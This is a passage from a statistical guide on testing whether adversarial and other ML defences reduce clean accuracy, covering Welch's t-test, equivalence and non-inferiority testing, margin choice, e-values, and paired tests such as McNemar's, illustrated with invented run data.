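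## What does Welch's t-test show about a defended model?

Even with a well-matched baseline, chance in training causes part of the measured difference in clean accuracy. Welch's t-test compares this difference with the variation between training runs. A significant result can be good evidence that a defence lowers clean accuracy, but a non-significant result is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

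### The calculation

Let x̄ be the mean clean accuracy of a group of runs, s its standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical run lies from the mean) and n the number of runs. With D for defended and U for undefended, the test statistic is

t = (x̄_D − x̄_U) / SE, where SE = √(s_D²/n_D + s_U²/n_U)

SE is the standard error of the difference, so t is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. With few runs, s is itself a rough estimate, and large values of t turn up by chance more often than a normal distribution would predict. The test therefore uses a t distribution, whose tails are heavier when it has fewer degrees of freedom. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula gives their number, ν:

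ν = (s_D²/n_D + s_U²/n_U)² / [ (s_D²/n_D)²/(n_D − 1) + (s_U²/n_U)²/(n_U − 1) ]

At the 0.05 level, |t| must exceed 1.96 when ν is very large, 2.31 when it is 8 and 2.78 when it is 4.

Suppose a team trains five models without a defence and five with it, and gets these clean accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Runs (%) | Mean | Variance, s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.9, 95.2, 95.0, 95.4, 95.0 | 95.1 | 0.040 |
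| Defended | 93.4, 95.0, 94.1, 95.3, 93.7 | 94.3 | 0.675 |

The estimated Δ is −0.8 points. The standard error is √(0.135 + 0.008) = 0.378, so t = −2.12. The formula gives ν = 4.5, close to the defended group's own 4 degrees of freedom, because that group contributes nearly all the uncertainty. The p-value is about 0.09 and the 95% interval runs from −1.81 to +0.21 points, so the team can report "no significant difference".

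### Why not Student's test?

Student's t-test, the older method, assumes that both groups have the same true variance and pools their data to estimate it. Welch (1938), in *The significance of the difference between two means*, warned that it may mislead when the variances differ, and found that a test that estimates each variance separately is less prone to bias. Satterthwaite published the approximation for the degrees of freedom in 1946, and Welch generalised the method in 1947. Welch's test is still approximate. Knopov and Shvai (2026) note in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that no exact test of the usual t form exists for comparing means when the variances may differ.

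When the groups are the same size, the two tests give the same t and differ only in the degrees of freedom. Student's test uses 8 for the ten runs, which lowers the p-value to 0.067. The difference is larger when the group sizes are unequal, which may well happen when adversarial training makes each defended run take a lot of compute. With ten undefended runs and five defended ones, and the same means and variances as before, Student's test gives p = 0.01 and Welch's about 0.09. Student's test understates the uncertainty here because it pools the variances, giving more weight to the larger group, which also varies less. With five undefended runs and ten defended ones, pooling overstates the uncertainty, and Student's test gives p = 0.055 and Welch's 0.014.

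There are good reasons to expect unequal variances when only one group is defended. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with nothing changed but the seed. Fully trained, the runs averaged 94.42% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Their errors on different test images were almost independent, in which case

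variance of accuracy = (1/m²) · Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

where m is the number of test images and eᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. An image that every run gets right adds nothing to the variance, and neither does one that every run gets wrong. The images that add most are those that half the runs get right. If 1,000 of 10,000 test images were such toss-ups and the rest were certain, the standard deviation would be 0.16 points. With 3,000 toss-ups it would be 0.27. A defended model that makes more mistakes probably has more toss-ups, although it could also make the same mistakes every time.

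Measured standard deviations for defended models tend to be larger than Jordan's 0.15. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), two forms of adversarial training had standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.25 points over four CIFAR-10 runs each. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports 0.27 over five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. Randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of each input, varied more. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), nine CIFAR-10 runs at each of three noise levels had standard deviations of 0.61, 0.40 and 1.86 points. These set-ups differ from Jordan's, and four or five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but these results are little reason to assume that defended and undefended models have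 equal variances.

R runs Welch's t-test by default, but Python's SciPy library runs it only if the user sets an option, as Krishnamachari (2026) points out in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "the same"

The interval for the ten runs includes a loss of 1.8 points, which would raise the error rate from 4.9% to 6.7%, over a third more mistakes. The estimate of −0.8 is as far from −1.6 as from zero, so a test of the hypothesis "the defence lowers accuracy by 1.6 points" would give the same p-value of 0.09. If a p-value above 0.05 were enough to accept "no loss", it would also be enough to accept "a loss of 1.6 points".

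Altman and Bland (1995) describe this mistake in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile, which is about how often a test at the 0.05 level finds a difference between identical treatments. A non-significant result was therefore almost certain whether or not the difference existed. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

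Repeated non-significant results don't establish sameness either. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant effect, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Two dozen papers could likewise each fail to detect a real drop in clean accuracy caused by a defence.

The mistake is common in animal research as well as in psychology. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 278 statements about non-significant results in abstracts and classed 63% as claims of no effect and only 26% as correct reports of no significant difference.

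Changing to another test of difference doesn't help. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and doesn't assume normality, gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the ten runs. A team that mistakes non-significance for evidence of a match would find this even more reassuring, although the data are the same.

### Small, noisy experiments make the claim easier

A team that counts a non-significant result as success benefits from running fewer models. The table uses the means and variances from the ten-run example and changes only the number of runs per group. The last column gives the largest estimated accuracy loss that would still be non-significant.

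| Runs per group | p-value | 95% interval for Δ | Largest non-significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | −6.7 to +5.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.23 | −2.7 to +1.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.09 | −1.8 to +0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −1.4 to −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 20 | <0.001 | −1.2 to −0.4 | 0.4 |

With two runs per group, the team could measure a loss of more than 5 points and still report no significant difference, while with ten runs even the 0.8-point loss would be significant. Knopov and Shvai write that claims of equal performance in machine learning often rest on only two or three runs per method. Training is expensive, so few of these teams are likely to have chosen a small experiment to hide a loss.

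Noise has the same effect, so an erratic defence can pass the test while a steadier one with a much smaller loss fails. Suppose one defended run reaches only 60% instead of 93.4%. The defended group's mean falls to 87.6%, an estimated loss of 7.5 points, yet the p-value rises from 0.09 to 0.34 because the failed run increases the standard error so much. If the defended runs had instead been half as spread out around their original mean, the original 0.8-point loss would have been significant, with p = 0.008.

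Hoenig and Heisey (2001) object in *The Abuse of Power* to accepting that two treatments are the same whenever their difference is non-significant. Better data should make it easier to show that two treatments are practically the same, but under this rule better data make it harder, because the estimate has to be closer to zero to be non-significant. *Statistical significance and its critics* (2022) adds that such a rule would often miss real effects. A rough calculation suggests that, in the ten-run design, it would miss a true 1-point loss about half the time.

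### Large experiments make trivial losses significant

A large experiment can lead to the opposite mistake. If two groups each had 60,000 runs with Jordan's standard deviation of 0.15 points, a difference of 0.0017 points would be significant. On 10,000 test images, that is about a sixth of one image per run. This is too small a difference to justify rejecting a defence, but a paper could correctly report it as a "statistically significant loss of clean accuracy".

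Murphy and colleagues argue that a true effect is rarely exactly zero, and that usually only its size and direction are in doubt. This is very plausible for adversarial training, which changes almost every weight in a network. If the true Δ is almost never exactly zero, a large enough experiment will almost always find a difference, so whether the result is significant depends partly on how many runs the team did. Krishnamachari advises reporting the estimated effect first, then its interval, and the test result last.

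### Observed power does not repair the claim

Authors sometimes support a non-significant result by calculating the experiment's power afterwards. They argue that if the power was high, the experiment would have detected a loss, so there probably wasn't one. They usually calculate observed power, which assumes that the measured difference and spread are the true ones. For the ten runs, observed power is roughly 40%.

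Hoenig and Heisey show that this number adds nothing to the p-value. In the simplest case, a one-sided test with a known standard deviation and a 0.05 significance level,

observed power = Φ(z − 1.645)

Here z is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. The p-value is 1 − Φ(z), so each number determines the other. At p = 0.05, observed power is exactly 50%, and any larger p-value gives less. Authors can therefore never find that a result was non-significant *and* that its observed power was high. (In a two-sided test a borderline result can slightly exceed 50%, and some unusual tests are exceptions.)

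Using observed power as support for the null hypothesis also ranks experiments in the wrong order. A p-value of 0.08 corresponds to an observed power of about 41%, and a p-value of 0.5 to 5%. By this reasoning, the first experiment is better evidence of no effect, even though its estimate is more standard errors away from zero.

A version of the power argument that seems more reasonable calculates the power to detect a loss that would matter in practice. Hoenig and Heisey give an example with an estimated effect of 2 and a standard error of 1.0255, where the result is just short of significance and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The test had a 97.4% chance of detecting a true effect of 4, so the power argument would rule that value out, even though it lies inside the interval. The argument fails because power is calculated over all the results the experiment might have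 produced, without taking the observed result into account. A precise experiment does put a tighter limit on the loss, but the interval already shows that limit.

These objections don't apply to every power calculation made after the data are in. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) defines the disputed practice as calculating power from the completed study's own effect estimate, and cites earlier warnings against extending the criticism to all later power analyses. A reader can reasonably use a spread measured elsewhere to calculate whether five runs could have detected a 1-point loss. This helps in judging the design or planning a larger experiment, but it doesn't turn a non-significant result into evidence of no loss.

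### What the test can support

Welch's test is useful for detecting a loss. If the ten-run table had described ten runs per group, the p-value of 0.01 would have been fairly strong evidence that the defence lowers clean accuracy, and the interval for the loss would have been 0.2 to 1.4 points. An equivalence test uses the same standard error and degrees of freedom. On the original ten runs, it fails to show that the difference is within 1 point, so those runs don't establish whether the defence lowers clean accuracy.

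The test assumes that the runs are independent, so five saved versions of one model count as one run. A team must not drop runs because of disappointing accuracy, and it should not use test accuracy to decide when to stop training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, stopped training each of their ten MNIST models once it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set, which probably helps explain why the accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. That rule suited their purpose of comparing robustness at similar accuracy, but it would be unsuitable for measuring a difference in clean accuracy.

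Le and Cao's results also show that the number of runs a team needs depends on what it is measuring. For each model, they counted how many of 100 images provably kept the same classification under any permitted perturbation. At one attack budget, this share had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the ten seeds. A paper that reports better robustness with no loss of clean accuracy may therefore have enough runs to measure clean accuracy precisely but far too few to measure robustness.

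The other assumption is that the group means are roughly normal. Clean accuracy averages over thousands of items, which helps, and Jordan's near-independent errors would give a nearly normal distribution, but occasional training failures, like the 60% run above, would make it non-normal. Five runs are too few to check whether the distribution is normal. *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test* (2025) describes simulations in which the test kept false positives near 5% for normal data with unequal variances and group sizes, but produced too many for skewed data with unequal group sizes. Training the same number of models in each group is therefore a sensible precaution.

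Finally, the test compares only means. This can matter in security work, where engineers use Welch's test to check whether a chip's power consumption reveals secret data. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) used a test that compares whole distributions and found leaks that Welch's test had missed. Comparing only means can also be a problem for an operator who deploys a single defended model, because that model may come from the low end of the accuracy range. In the ten-run example, the worst defended run is 1.5 points below the worst undefended one, almost twice the difference in means.

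## How can equivalence or non-inferiority be shown?

Welch's t-test takes "no difference" as its null hypothesis, which weak data tend to fail to reject. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the defence changes clean accuracy by at least the margin δ. A team can claim equivalence only if its data reject that hypothesis, which is harder with a small or noisy experiment.

### From generic drugs to training runs

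The method comes from generic drug testing, where a manufacturer has to show that its copy delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, compared it with the usual practice of the time, which was to test for a difference at the 5% level. If the result was not significant, and the estimated power to detect a difference that mattered was at least 80%, the company declared the two products equivalent.

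Schuirmann showed that more precise data can make this rule less likely to find two products equivalent. Suppose a difference of 20 units would matter and a small study estimates the difference at 10. The products pass the rule if the standard error is 6, but fail if it is 2, because the same estimate is then significantly different from zero. With two one-sided tests (TOST), the products instead fail if the standard error is 6, because the data don't rule out a true difference above 20, and pass if it is 2.

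The old rule also had no fixed error rate. If two products differed by exactly the amount that mattered, the chance of declaring them equivalent could reach 6% in a study with 10 degrees of freedom and 12% in one with 100. With TOST, that chance never exceeds the chosen significance level, provided the test's assumptions hold.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, brought the method to psychologists, with a spreadsheet and an R package for the calculations. Lakens points out that no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but researchers can reject effects large enough to matter. Knopov and Shvai apply the method to machine learning, treating each training run as one observation.

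### The two tests

Let Δ̂ be the estimated clean difference, and take SE and the degrees of freedom ν from Welch's test. The two test statistics are

T₋ = (Δ̂ + δ) / SE and T₊ = (Δ̂ − δ) / SE

T₋ tests the hypothesis that the defence lowers clean accuracy by δ or more, and a large positive value is evidence against it. T₊ tests the hypothesis that the defence raises clean accuracy by δ or more, and a large negative value is evidence against it. Each test has a one-sided p-value from the t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The team can claim equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05, so the larger one is the p-value of the whole procedure.

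These two tests don't need the correction that running multiple tests usually requires. The true Δ can't be both a large loss and a large gain, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. If the true loss is exactly δ, T₋ wrongly rejects its null hypothesis 5% of the time. A claim of equivalence also requires T₊ to reject, so false claims occur at most 5% of the time. As with Welch's test itself, the 5% is approximate.

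A 5% TOST succeeds exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ, so checking the interval is a simpler way to carry out the procedure. To see why, let t* be the value that a t variable with ν degrees of freedom exceeds 5% of the time. Then T₋ is greater than t* exactly when Δ̂ − t*·SE is greater than −δ, and T₊ is less than −t* exactly when Δ̂ + t*·SE is less than δ. The ends of the 90% interval are Δ̂ − t*·SE and Δ̂ + t*·SE.

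For the ten runs in the earlier example, Δ̂ is −0.8 points, SE is 0.378 and t* is about 2.07, so the 90% interval runs from −1.58 to −0.02. With a margin of 1 point, T₋ is 0.2/0.378 = 0.53, with a p-value of about 0.31, and T₊ is −4.76, with a p-value of about 0.003. The data rule out a gain of 1 point or more, but not a loss that large, so the test does not show equivalence. With a margin of 2 points, T₋ is 3.17 and the larger of the two p-values is about 0.015, so the test does show equivalence.

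The failure at the 1-point margin doesn't show that the loss is more than 1 point. As Schuirmann stresses, a study that fails to establish equivalence has not established a difference, and a better study of the same products might still find them equivalent. These ten runs were also too noisy to meet any margin below 0.78 points, because the 90% interval would have extended that far to either side of zero even if the two group means had been identical.

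### Different, equivalent, both or neither

Lakens recommends considering the test of difference and the test of equivalence together, which gives four possible outcomes. All four can come from the same estimated loss of 0.8 points. The table compares the five runs per group with a hypothetical experiment that has 20 runs per group and the same means and variances:

| | Equivalence not shown | Equivalence shown |
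|---|---|---|
| **No difference detected** | 5 runs, 1-point margin: the data settle neither question | 5 runs, 2-point margin: any loss is smaller than 2 points |
| **Difference detected** | 20 runs, 1-point margin: there is a loss, and it may exceed 1 point | 20 runs, 2-point margin: there is a loss, but it is smaller than 2 points |

Welch's test alone can't distinguish the two cells in the top row, and only the right-hand cell supports a claim about the size of the loss. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give a heart-rate example of the bottom-right case, in which a large sample shows that two groups differ, but by less than three beats per minute. They offer a free online calculator for equivalence tests, including the Welch version.

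### A 90% or a 95% interval?

Lakens uses the 90% interval, as do Tomek and colleagues and the drug regulators who assess generic drugs. Other guides use the stricter 95% interval. Krishnamachari tells computing researchers to check whether it lies within the margins, and the European Medicines Agency requires it in its guideline on choosing a non-inferiority margin. The agency's 2025 draft is meant to replace that guideline.

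Using the 95% interval amounts to running each one-sided test at 2.5% instead of 5%. For non-inferiority, this makes "not worse" as hard to establish as "better", since an ordinary two-sided test at 5% also allows a 2.5% error in each direction. The choice of interval can decide the outcome, as it does for the ten runs when the margin is 1.7 points. They pass under the 90% rule but fail under the 95% rule, because the 95% interval starts at −1.81. A team should therefore choose the interval before seeing the results and report which one it used.

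### When only a loss matters

For most defences, non-inferiority is a more useful claim than equivalence, because a gain in clean accuracy is not a problem. A non-inferiority test uses only T₋.

When the estimate is a loss, the equivalence and non-inferiority tests give the same p-value, because T₋ gives the larger of the two p-values in the equivalence test. For the ten runs, it is 0.31 with a margin of 1 point and 0.015 with a margin of 2 points. A team therefore can't turn a failed result into a pass by switching from equivalence to non-inferiority. Non-inferiority has an advantage when planning the experiment, because a defence with no true effect is more likely to pass one test than two.

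Two-sided equivalence is the right claim when a gain would be a problem as well as a loss. This applies when an experiment needs two models with matched clean accuracy, for example to compare their robustness. It also applies to a claim that a component makes no difference in either direction, such as the one Lin and colleagues made about part of their purifier.

An upper limit can also reveal a faulty comparison. A non-inferiority test, which has no upper limit, would have passed the defences that seemed to improve BackdoorBench's under-trained models. Lakens notes that the two margins don't have to be equal, so a team could use −0.5 and +1.5 points. The lower limit would protect users from a loss of accuracy, and the upper one would prompt a check of the baseline.

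Neither test shows that two models behave alike on individual inputs. A defended model and its baseline could have the same accuracy even if each misclassified 300 test images that the other got right.

### The region of practical equivalence

The Bayesian counterpart uses the same limits, −δ and δ, and the range between them is called the region of practical equivalence. The analyst chooses a prior distribution for Δ, updates it with the data, and reports the probability that Δ lies inside the region. With a prior that favours no particular value, the ten runs give a probability of roughly 69% that the difference is within 1 point and 98% that it is within 2.

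These are direct statements about Δ, which a p-value can't provide, and they distinguish a model that narrowly misses the margin from one that misses it by a lot. But they depend on the prior, so an analyst who gave weight to the losses of about 8 points Bunzel found for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 would get lower probabilities. Knopov and Shvai point out that this approach, unlike TOST, doesn't control the rate of false claims. Lakens regards the two as answers to different questions and suggests reporting them side by side. Both require the analyst to choose δ.

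### Deriving the margin from the cost of errors

*Conditional equivalence testing* notes that a claim of equivalence means nothing if the margin is too wide, and that the study will probably fail to establish the claim if the margin is too narrow. Schuirmann says the margin should be chosen by experts in medicine and pharmaceutics, "not by the statistician". For a defence, the experts are the people who know the consequences of the model's errors in use.

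Suppose that a share *q* of inputs are attacks, that the defence raises robust accuracy by *g* points, and that an error under attack does *k* times as much harm as an ordinary error. The defence prevents more harm than it causes if the clean cost is less than

g · k · q / (1 − q)

If a defence raises robust accuracy by 60 points, the break-even loss in clean accuracy is 1.2 points when one input in a thousand is an attack and an error under attack does 20 times the harm of an error on a clean input. The break-even loss is 6.7 points when one input in ten is an attack and all errors are equally harmful.

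The margin should be smaller than the break-even loss, because at break-even the defence has no net benefit. In the first example, a team that wants to keep at least half the benefit would choose a margin of 0.6 points. The ten runs could not have met that margin, whatever their mean accuracies. The team should also use a cautious value for *g*, because if a stronger attack later halves the gain to 30 points, a loss of 0.6 points will cancel the benefit.

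Few teams know *q* and *k* well. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking for the smallest result that would change practice, which here means the smallest accuracy loss that would make an operator switch the defence off. Krishnamachari suggests tying the margin to a service agreement, an energy budget or a known noise floor. The noise floor is the weakest of these for a defence, because differences between training runs average out over many runs, while a loss caused by the defence affects every model trained with it.

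When nothing practical determines the margin, Lakens suggests that psychologists use the smallest effect the available sample could reliably detect, which is about 0.41 standard deviations with 100 people per group. Lakens admits that such a margin can't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone. This approach is poorly suited to testing defences, because a team that trained fewer models would get a wider margin, even though the harm done by an extra error doesn't depend on how many models the team trained.

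Margins in standard deviations have a similar fault, because they allow a larger loss in percentage points for a defence whose accuracy varies more between runs. Accuracy has a natural unit, so the margin should be in percentage points.

### Absolute and relative margins

A margin of 1 point means very different things for an inaccurate model and an accurate one:

| Baseline error rate | Largest rise in errors under a 1-point margin | A 10% rise in errors, in points |
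|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 2 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 0.5% | 200% | 0.05 |

An absolute margin follows directly from the cost calculation, because harm depends on how many errors the defence adds. But teams often pick a round number customary for harder tasks, which could let the error rate triple on an easy task. The problem is worse for false refusals. If a safeguard refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a 1-percentage-point margin would let its replacement refuse 21 times as much.

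The base of a relative margin also matters. If the baseline has 95.1% accuracy, a margin of "within 2% of baseline accuracy" allows a loss of 1.9 points, which means 39% more errors. A limit on the ratio of the error rates is clearer when errors are rare.

The baseline's error rate is itself an estimate, so testing such a limit requires a small change to the method. If the defended model may make at most *r* times as many errors as the baseline, the team can test whether the defended error rate minus *r* times the baseline's is below zero. The standard error of this difference is √(s_D²/n_D + r²·s_U²/n_U). By this test, the ten runs rule out only a rise in errors of about a third or more.

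Schuirmann's alternative is to analyse logarithms, which turns a ratio into a difference. Tomek and colleagues note that for generic drugs, the 90% interval for the ratio of copy to original must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Those limits are equally far from 1 on a logarithmic scale.

### Fixing the margin in advance

Any experiment can show equivalence if the margin is wide enough. A team that chose a margin of 2 points after seeing the interval from −1.58 to −0.02 could claim equivalence, but it might have chosen 3 points if the interval had started at −2.5. Recording the margin in a dated plan before seeing the results prevents the team from fitting the margin to them.

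Lakens also asks authors who claim equivalence in an abstract to state the margin there. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) illustrates why this would help. Brom and Weigang used inputs with typing errors to train a model that chooses among options described in text, and their abstract reports better accuracy on noisy text "with no loss on clean text". They planned the analysis before the runs, with 95% intervals and a margin of 2 points, but they give the margin only in a table. Someone who reads only the abstract can't tell whether "no loss" means no loss at all or a loss of less than 2 points.

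### How small losses add up

A margin that is reasonable for one defence may be too large for several. An operator might add a purifier, a detector and an output filter to the same model. If each passed a non-inferiority test alone with a 1-point margin, the three together could lower clean accuracy by almost 3 points, or by more if they interfere with one another.

Losses also accumulate if each new defence is compared with the previous one, a problem that statisticians who work on drug trials call biocreep. If five successive defences each lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, each would probably pass at a margin of 1 point with enough runs, yet accuracy would fall from 95.1% to 91.1%.

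The chance of a false pass also grows with the number of defences tested. If five defences each have a true loss equal to the margin, and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 23%.

To prevent this, the operator can set one margin for the total loss and test the whole system against an undefended baseline. The baseline has to include the same improvements in training and data as the defended system. Otherwise, ordinary progress between versions would hide the accumulated loss.

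### If nobody fixed a margin

Many experiments on defences don't set a margin in advance, and researchers can't choose one afterwards and present it as planned. They can still report the tightest margin that the data support. For the ten runs, that is 1.58 points, the end of the 90% interval further from zero. The team can then write that its data rule out a loss of 1.6 points or more at the 5% level.

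Two recent papers on language models report their null results this way. In one, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight models whether someone had altered their internal computation, and their answers were almost exactly at chance. Ferrara used an equivalence test to show that any advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points on the chosen measure, rather than reporting only that the difference from chance was not significant.

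Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared the scores that old and new versions of a model gave to research proposals. Giving both versions the same facts changed the gap between them by 0.060 standard deviations (95% interval −0.039 to 0.158). They report that the data exclude effects of 0.143 standard deviations or more, a bound that matches the upper end of the 90% interval.

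Authors can also show how the conclusion changes over a range of margins. *Replication of null results* does this for 15 attempts to repeat null findings in cancer biology. The original project counted 11 of them as successes because the new results were also non-significant. With equivalence tests, fewer than half succeed even at a margin of one standard deviation. Matching the original success rate would take a margin of more than two standard deviations, which the paper calls unrealistic.

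Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that the tightest supported margin should be the main result even when a team could have fixed a margin in advance. If the significance level is fixed at 5%, the statement "the loss is smaller than this bound" is wrong in at most 5% of repeated experiments, even though the bound comes from the data. Rounding the bound up to 2 points keeps the error rate at or below 5%, but the test doesn't justify calling a loss of up to 2 points negligible.

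Koobs and Koning also show that the guarantee carries over to decisions. If an operator expects a million clean inputs and knows the cost of an error, a bound of 1.58 points lets them plan for at most 15,800 extra errors, and the plan holds whenever the bound does. Another operator with different costs can use the same bound. A test at a fixed margin is enough only if the consequences depend solely on whether the true loss exceeds that margin, which Koobs and Koning think is rare.

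Koobs and Koning cite critics who object that a margin taken from the data passes its own test by construction. One critic adds that an identical repeat of the experiment would pass only half the time, and therefore considers the method unsuitable for confirming anything. Koobs and Koning reply that statistical methods should be compared by how useful their guarantees are for decisions. This reply is convincing for an operator who can work out the consequences of a given loss of accuracy, but less convincing for a paper that claims "no clean cost". Its authors benefit from a generous reading of the bound, and a margin set in advance limits how generous they can be.

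The 5% guarantee fails if the team also picks the significance level after seeing the results, for instance by quoting a 90% interval because the 95% interval was too wide. Koobs and Koning use e-values for this case. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value is at most 1 on average, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time and 100 at most 1% of the time.

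In the simplest version, the e-value against a loss of δ is the likelihood of the observed estimate if the true loss is zero, divided by its likelihood if the true loss is δ. The bound at the 5% level is the smallest loss beyond which every e-value is at least 20. The table applies this to the estimated loss of 0.8 points, pretending for simplicity that the standard error of 0.378 is known exactly:

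| Significance level | Bound if the level was fixed in advance | Bound if the level is chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 points | 1.94 points |
| 5% | 1.42 points | 2.02 points |
| 1% | 1.68 points | 2.20 points |

The freedom to choose the level afterwards widens the bound by 0.5 to 0.7 points here. The guarantee is also weaker than it may look, because it limits only the average, over repeated experiments, of the error rate divided by the level claimed. Among experiments where a team chose to claim 1%, the error rate can exceed 1%. The advantage is that a team can read the whole table before deciding what to report. E-values from independent studies of the same defence can also be multiplied together, so several small experiments can support a tighter bound than any of them could alone.

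What a team can say about the ten runs therefore depends on what it fixed before seeing them:

| Fixed in advance | What the team can say |
|---|---|
| A 2-point margin and a 5% level | The loss is smaller than the 2 points we had defined as negligible. |
| A 5% level only | The loss is smaller than 1.6 points, and readers must judge whether that is negligible. |
| Neither | The loss is smaller than a wider bound from e-values, at a level we chose after seeing the data. |

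## Should the test count training runs or test items?

The tests in the ten-run example treat each training run as one observation. Many evaluations of defences compare only one defended model with one undefended model, but use thousands of test items. Whether a team should count runs or items depends on what it wants to claim.

An operator replacing one model with another needs to know whether a particular defended checkpoint (one saved set of weights) is as accurate as a particular undefended one. Both models are fixed, so chance enters through the choice of test items, and the test should count items. A researcher who claims that a defence preserves clean accuracy is predicting what will happen when other people train models with it. Training also introduces chance here, so the test should count runs. A filter placed around a fixed model involves no new training, so items are usually the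 right unit to count, unless the claim extends to other models.

The two questions can have different answers. If the team in the ten-run example had trained only one model of each kind, it might have got its worst defended run (93.4%) and its best undefended one (95.4%), a loss of 2 points. It might equally have got a defended run at 95.3% and an undefended one at 94.9%, a gain of 0.4 points. With 10,000 test images, a test on items would almost certainly find the 2-point loss significant. That result would be correct for those two checkpoints but would not show how the defence affects the next model trained. Knopov and Shvai, who model run and item variance together, show that enlarging the test set cannot remove the variation between runs.

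### Counting the same evidence more than once

All the answers from one training run share the random effects of that run's training. A team with five runs per group and 10,000 test images therefore has 50,000 answers per group but only five independent samples of those effects. Treating all the answers as independent is a mistake called false replication. For the ten runs, it gives a standard error of 0.14 points instead of 0.38, and a p-value of about 0.00000002 instead of 0.09.

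False replication also makes equivalence easier to claim. The pooled 90% interval runs from −1.03 to −0.57 points, so the defence would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1.2 points. It fails with the correct interval, which extends to −1.58 points.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a pilot with three matched pairs of training runs, whose differences were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% interval for the mean difference is −0.023 to 0.069, which includes zero. A sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.25, the lowest that three pairs can produce. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, and two of the eight possible patterns of signs would give a mean at least this far from zero. The paper also reports a p-value of 0.41, from pooling prompts as if each were a new training run, but treats it as descriptive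 only. Such pooling uses the wrong sample, although it does not always exaggerate the evidence for a difference. Here it made the p-value larger.

Repeated passes over the same items cause a related problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether encouraging language models to reason for longer changed their accuracy on puzzles. Four models gained between 0.7 and 1.0 points, and an equivalence test on three passes per condition put the effect within 5 points of zero. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token, the passes differed only through small irregularities in the computation. Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge that the passes were not independent samples and call their equivalence claim "suggestive". A paired test on the 5,000 puzzles would have been stronger and needed no new model calls, but they had not linked each puzzle's outcomes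 across the two conditions. Their conclusion would probably survive, since even an unpaired 90% interval from 5,000 puzzles extends at most 1.6 points either side of the estimate.

Bhowmik handled repeats more carefully in the study of memory defences. Bhowmik ran each condition three times, which gave 600 answers to the 200 answerable questions, then took a majority vote on each question and analysed the 200 results. Treating all 600 answers as separate results would have made the intervals about 40% narrower without adding any questions. On three of the five conversations, the three baseline repeats had identical accuracy.

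### McNemar's test and the paired interval

Suppose that one undefended and one defended checkpoint classify the same 10,000 images, with these invented results:

| | Defended model right | Defended model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended model right** | 9,190 | 310 |
| **Undefended model wrong** | 260 | 240 |

The undefended model has 95.0% accuracy and the defended one 94.5%, so Δ is −0.5 points. The whole difference comes from the 570 images that only one model gets right. If the two models were equally accurate in general, each of those images would be equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. McNemar's test checks whether the split, 310 to 260, is too uneven for that. With b and c for the two counts, the statistic is

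(b − c)² / (b + c) = 50² / 570 = 4.39

which gives a p-value of about 0.04. An exact version uses the coin-toss probabilities directly and is better when few answers change.

An equivalence test needs the standard error of Δ. With n items, it is

SE = (1/n) · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

The standard error here is 0.24 points, and the 90% interval for Δ runs from −0.89 to −0.11. The interval excludes zero but lies within a 1-point margin, so there is a loss of less than 1 point. This conclusion applies only to these two checkpoints on images like the ones tested.

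An unpaired test, which uses only the accuracies of 95.0% and 94.5%, gives a p-value of about 0.11 and a 90% interval of −1.02 to 0.02, which extends just past the 1-point margin. The test therefore does not show that accuracy fell, or that any loss is smaller than 1 point. It is inconclusive because it assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. Unrelated mistakes would have produced about 995 images that only one model got right, but there were only 570, because the models tend to misclassify the same images.

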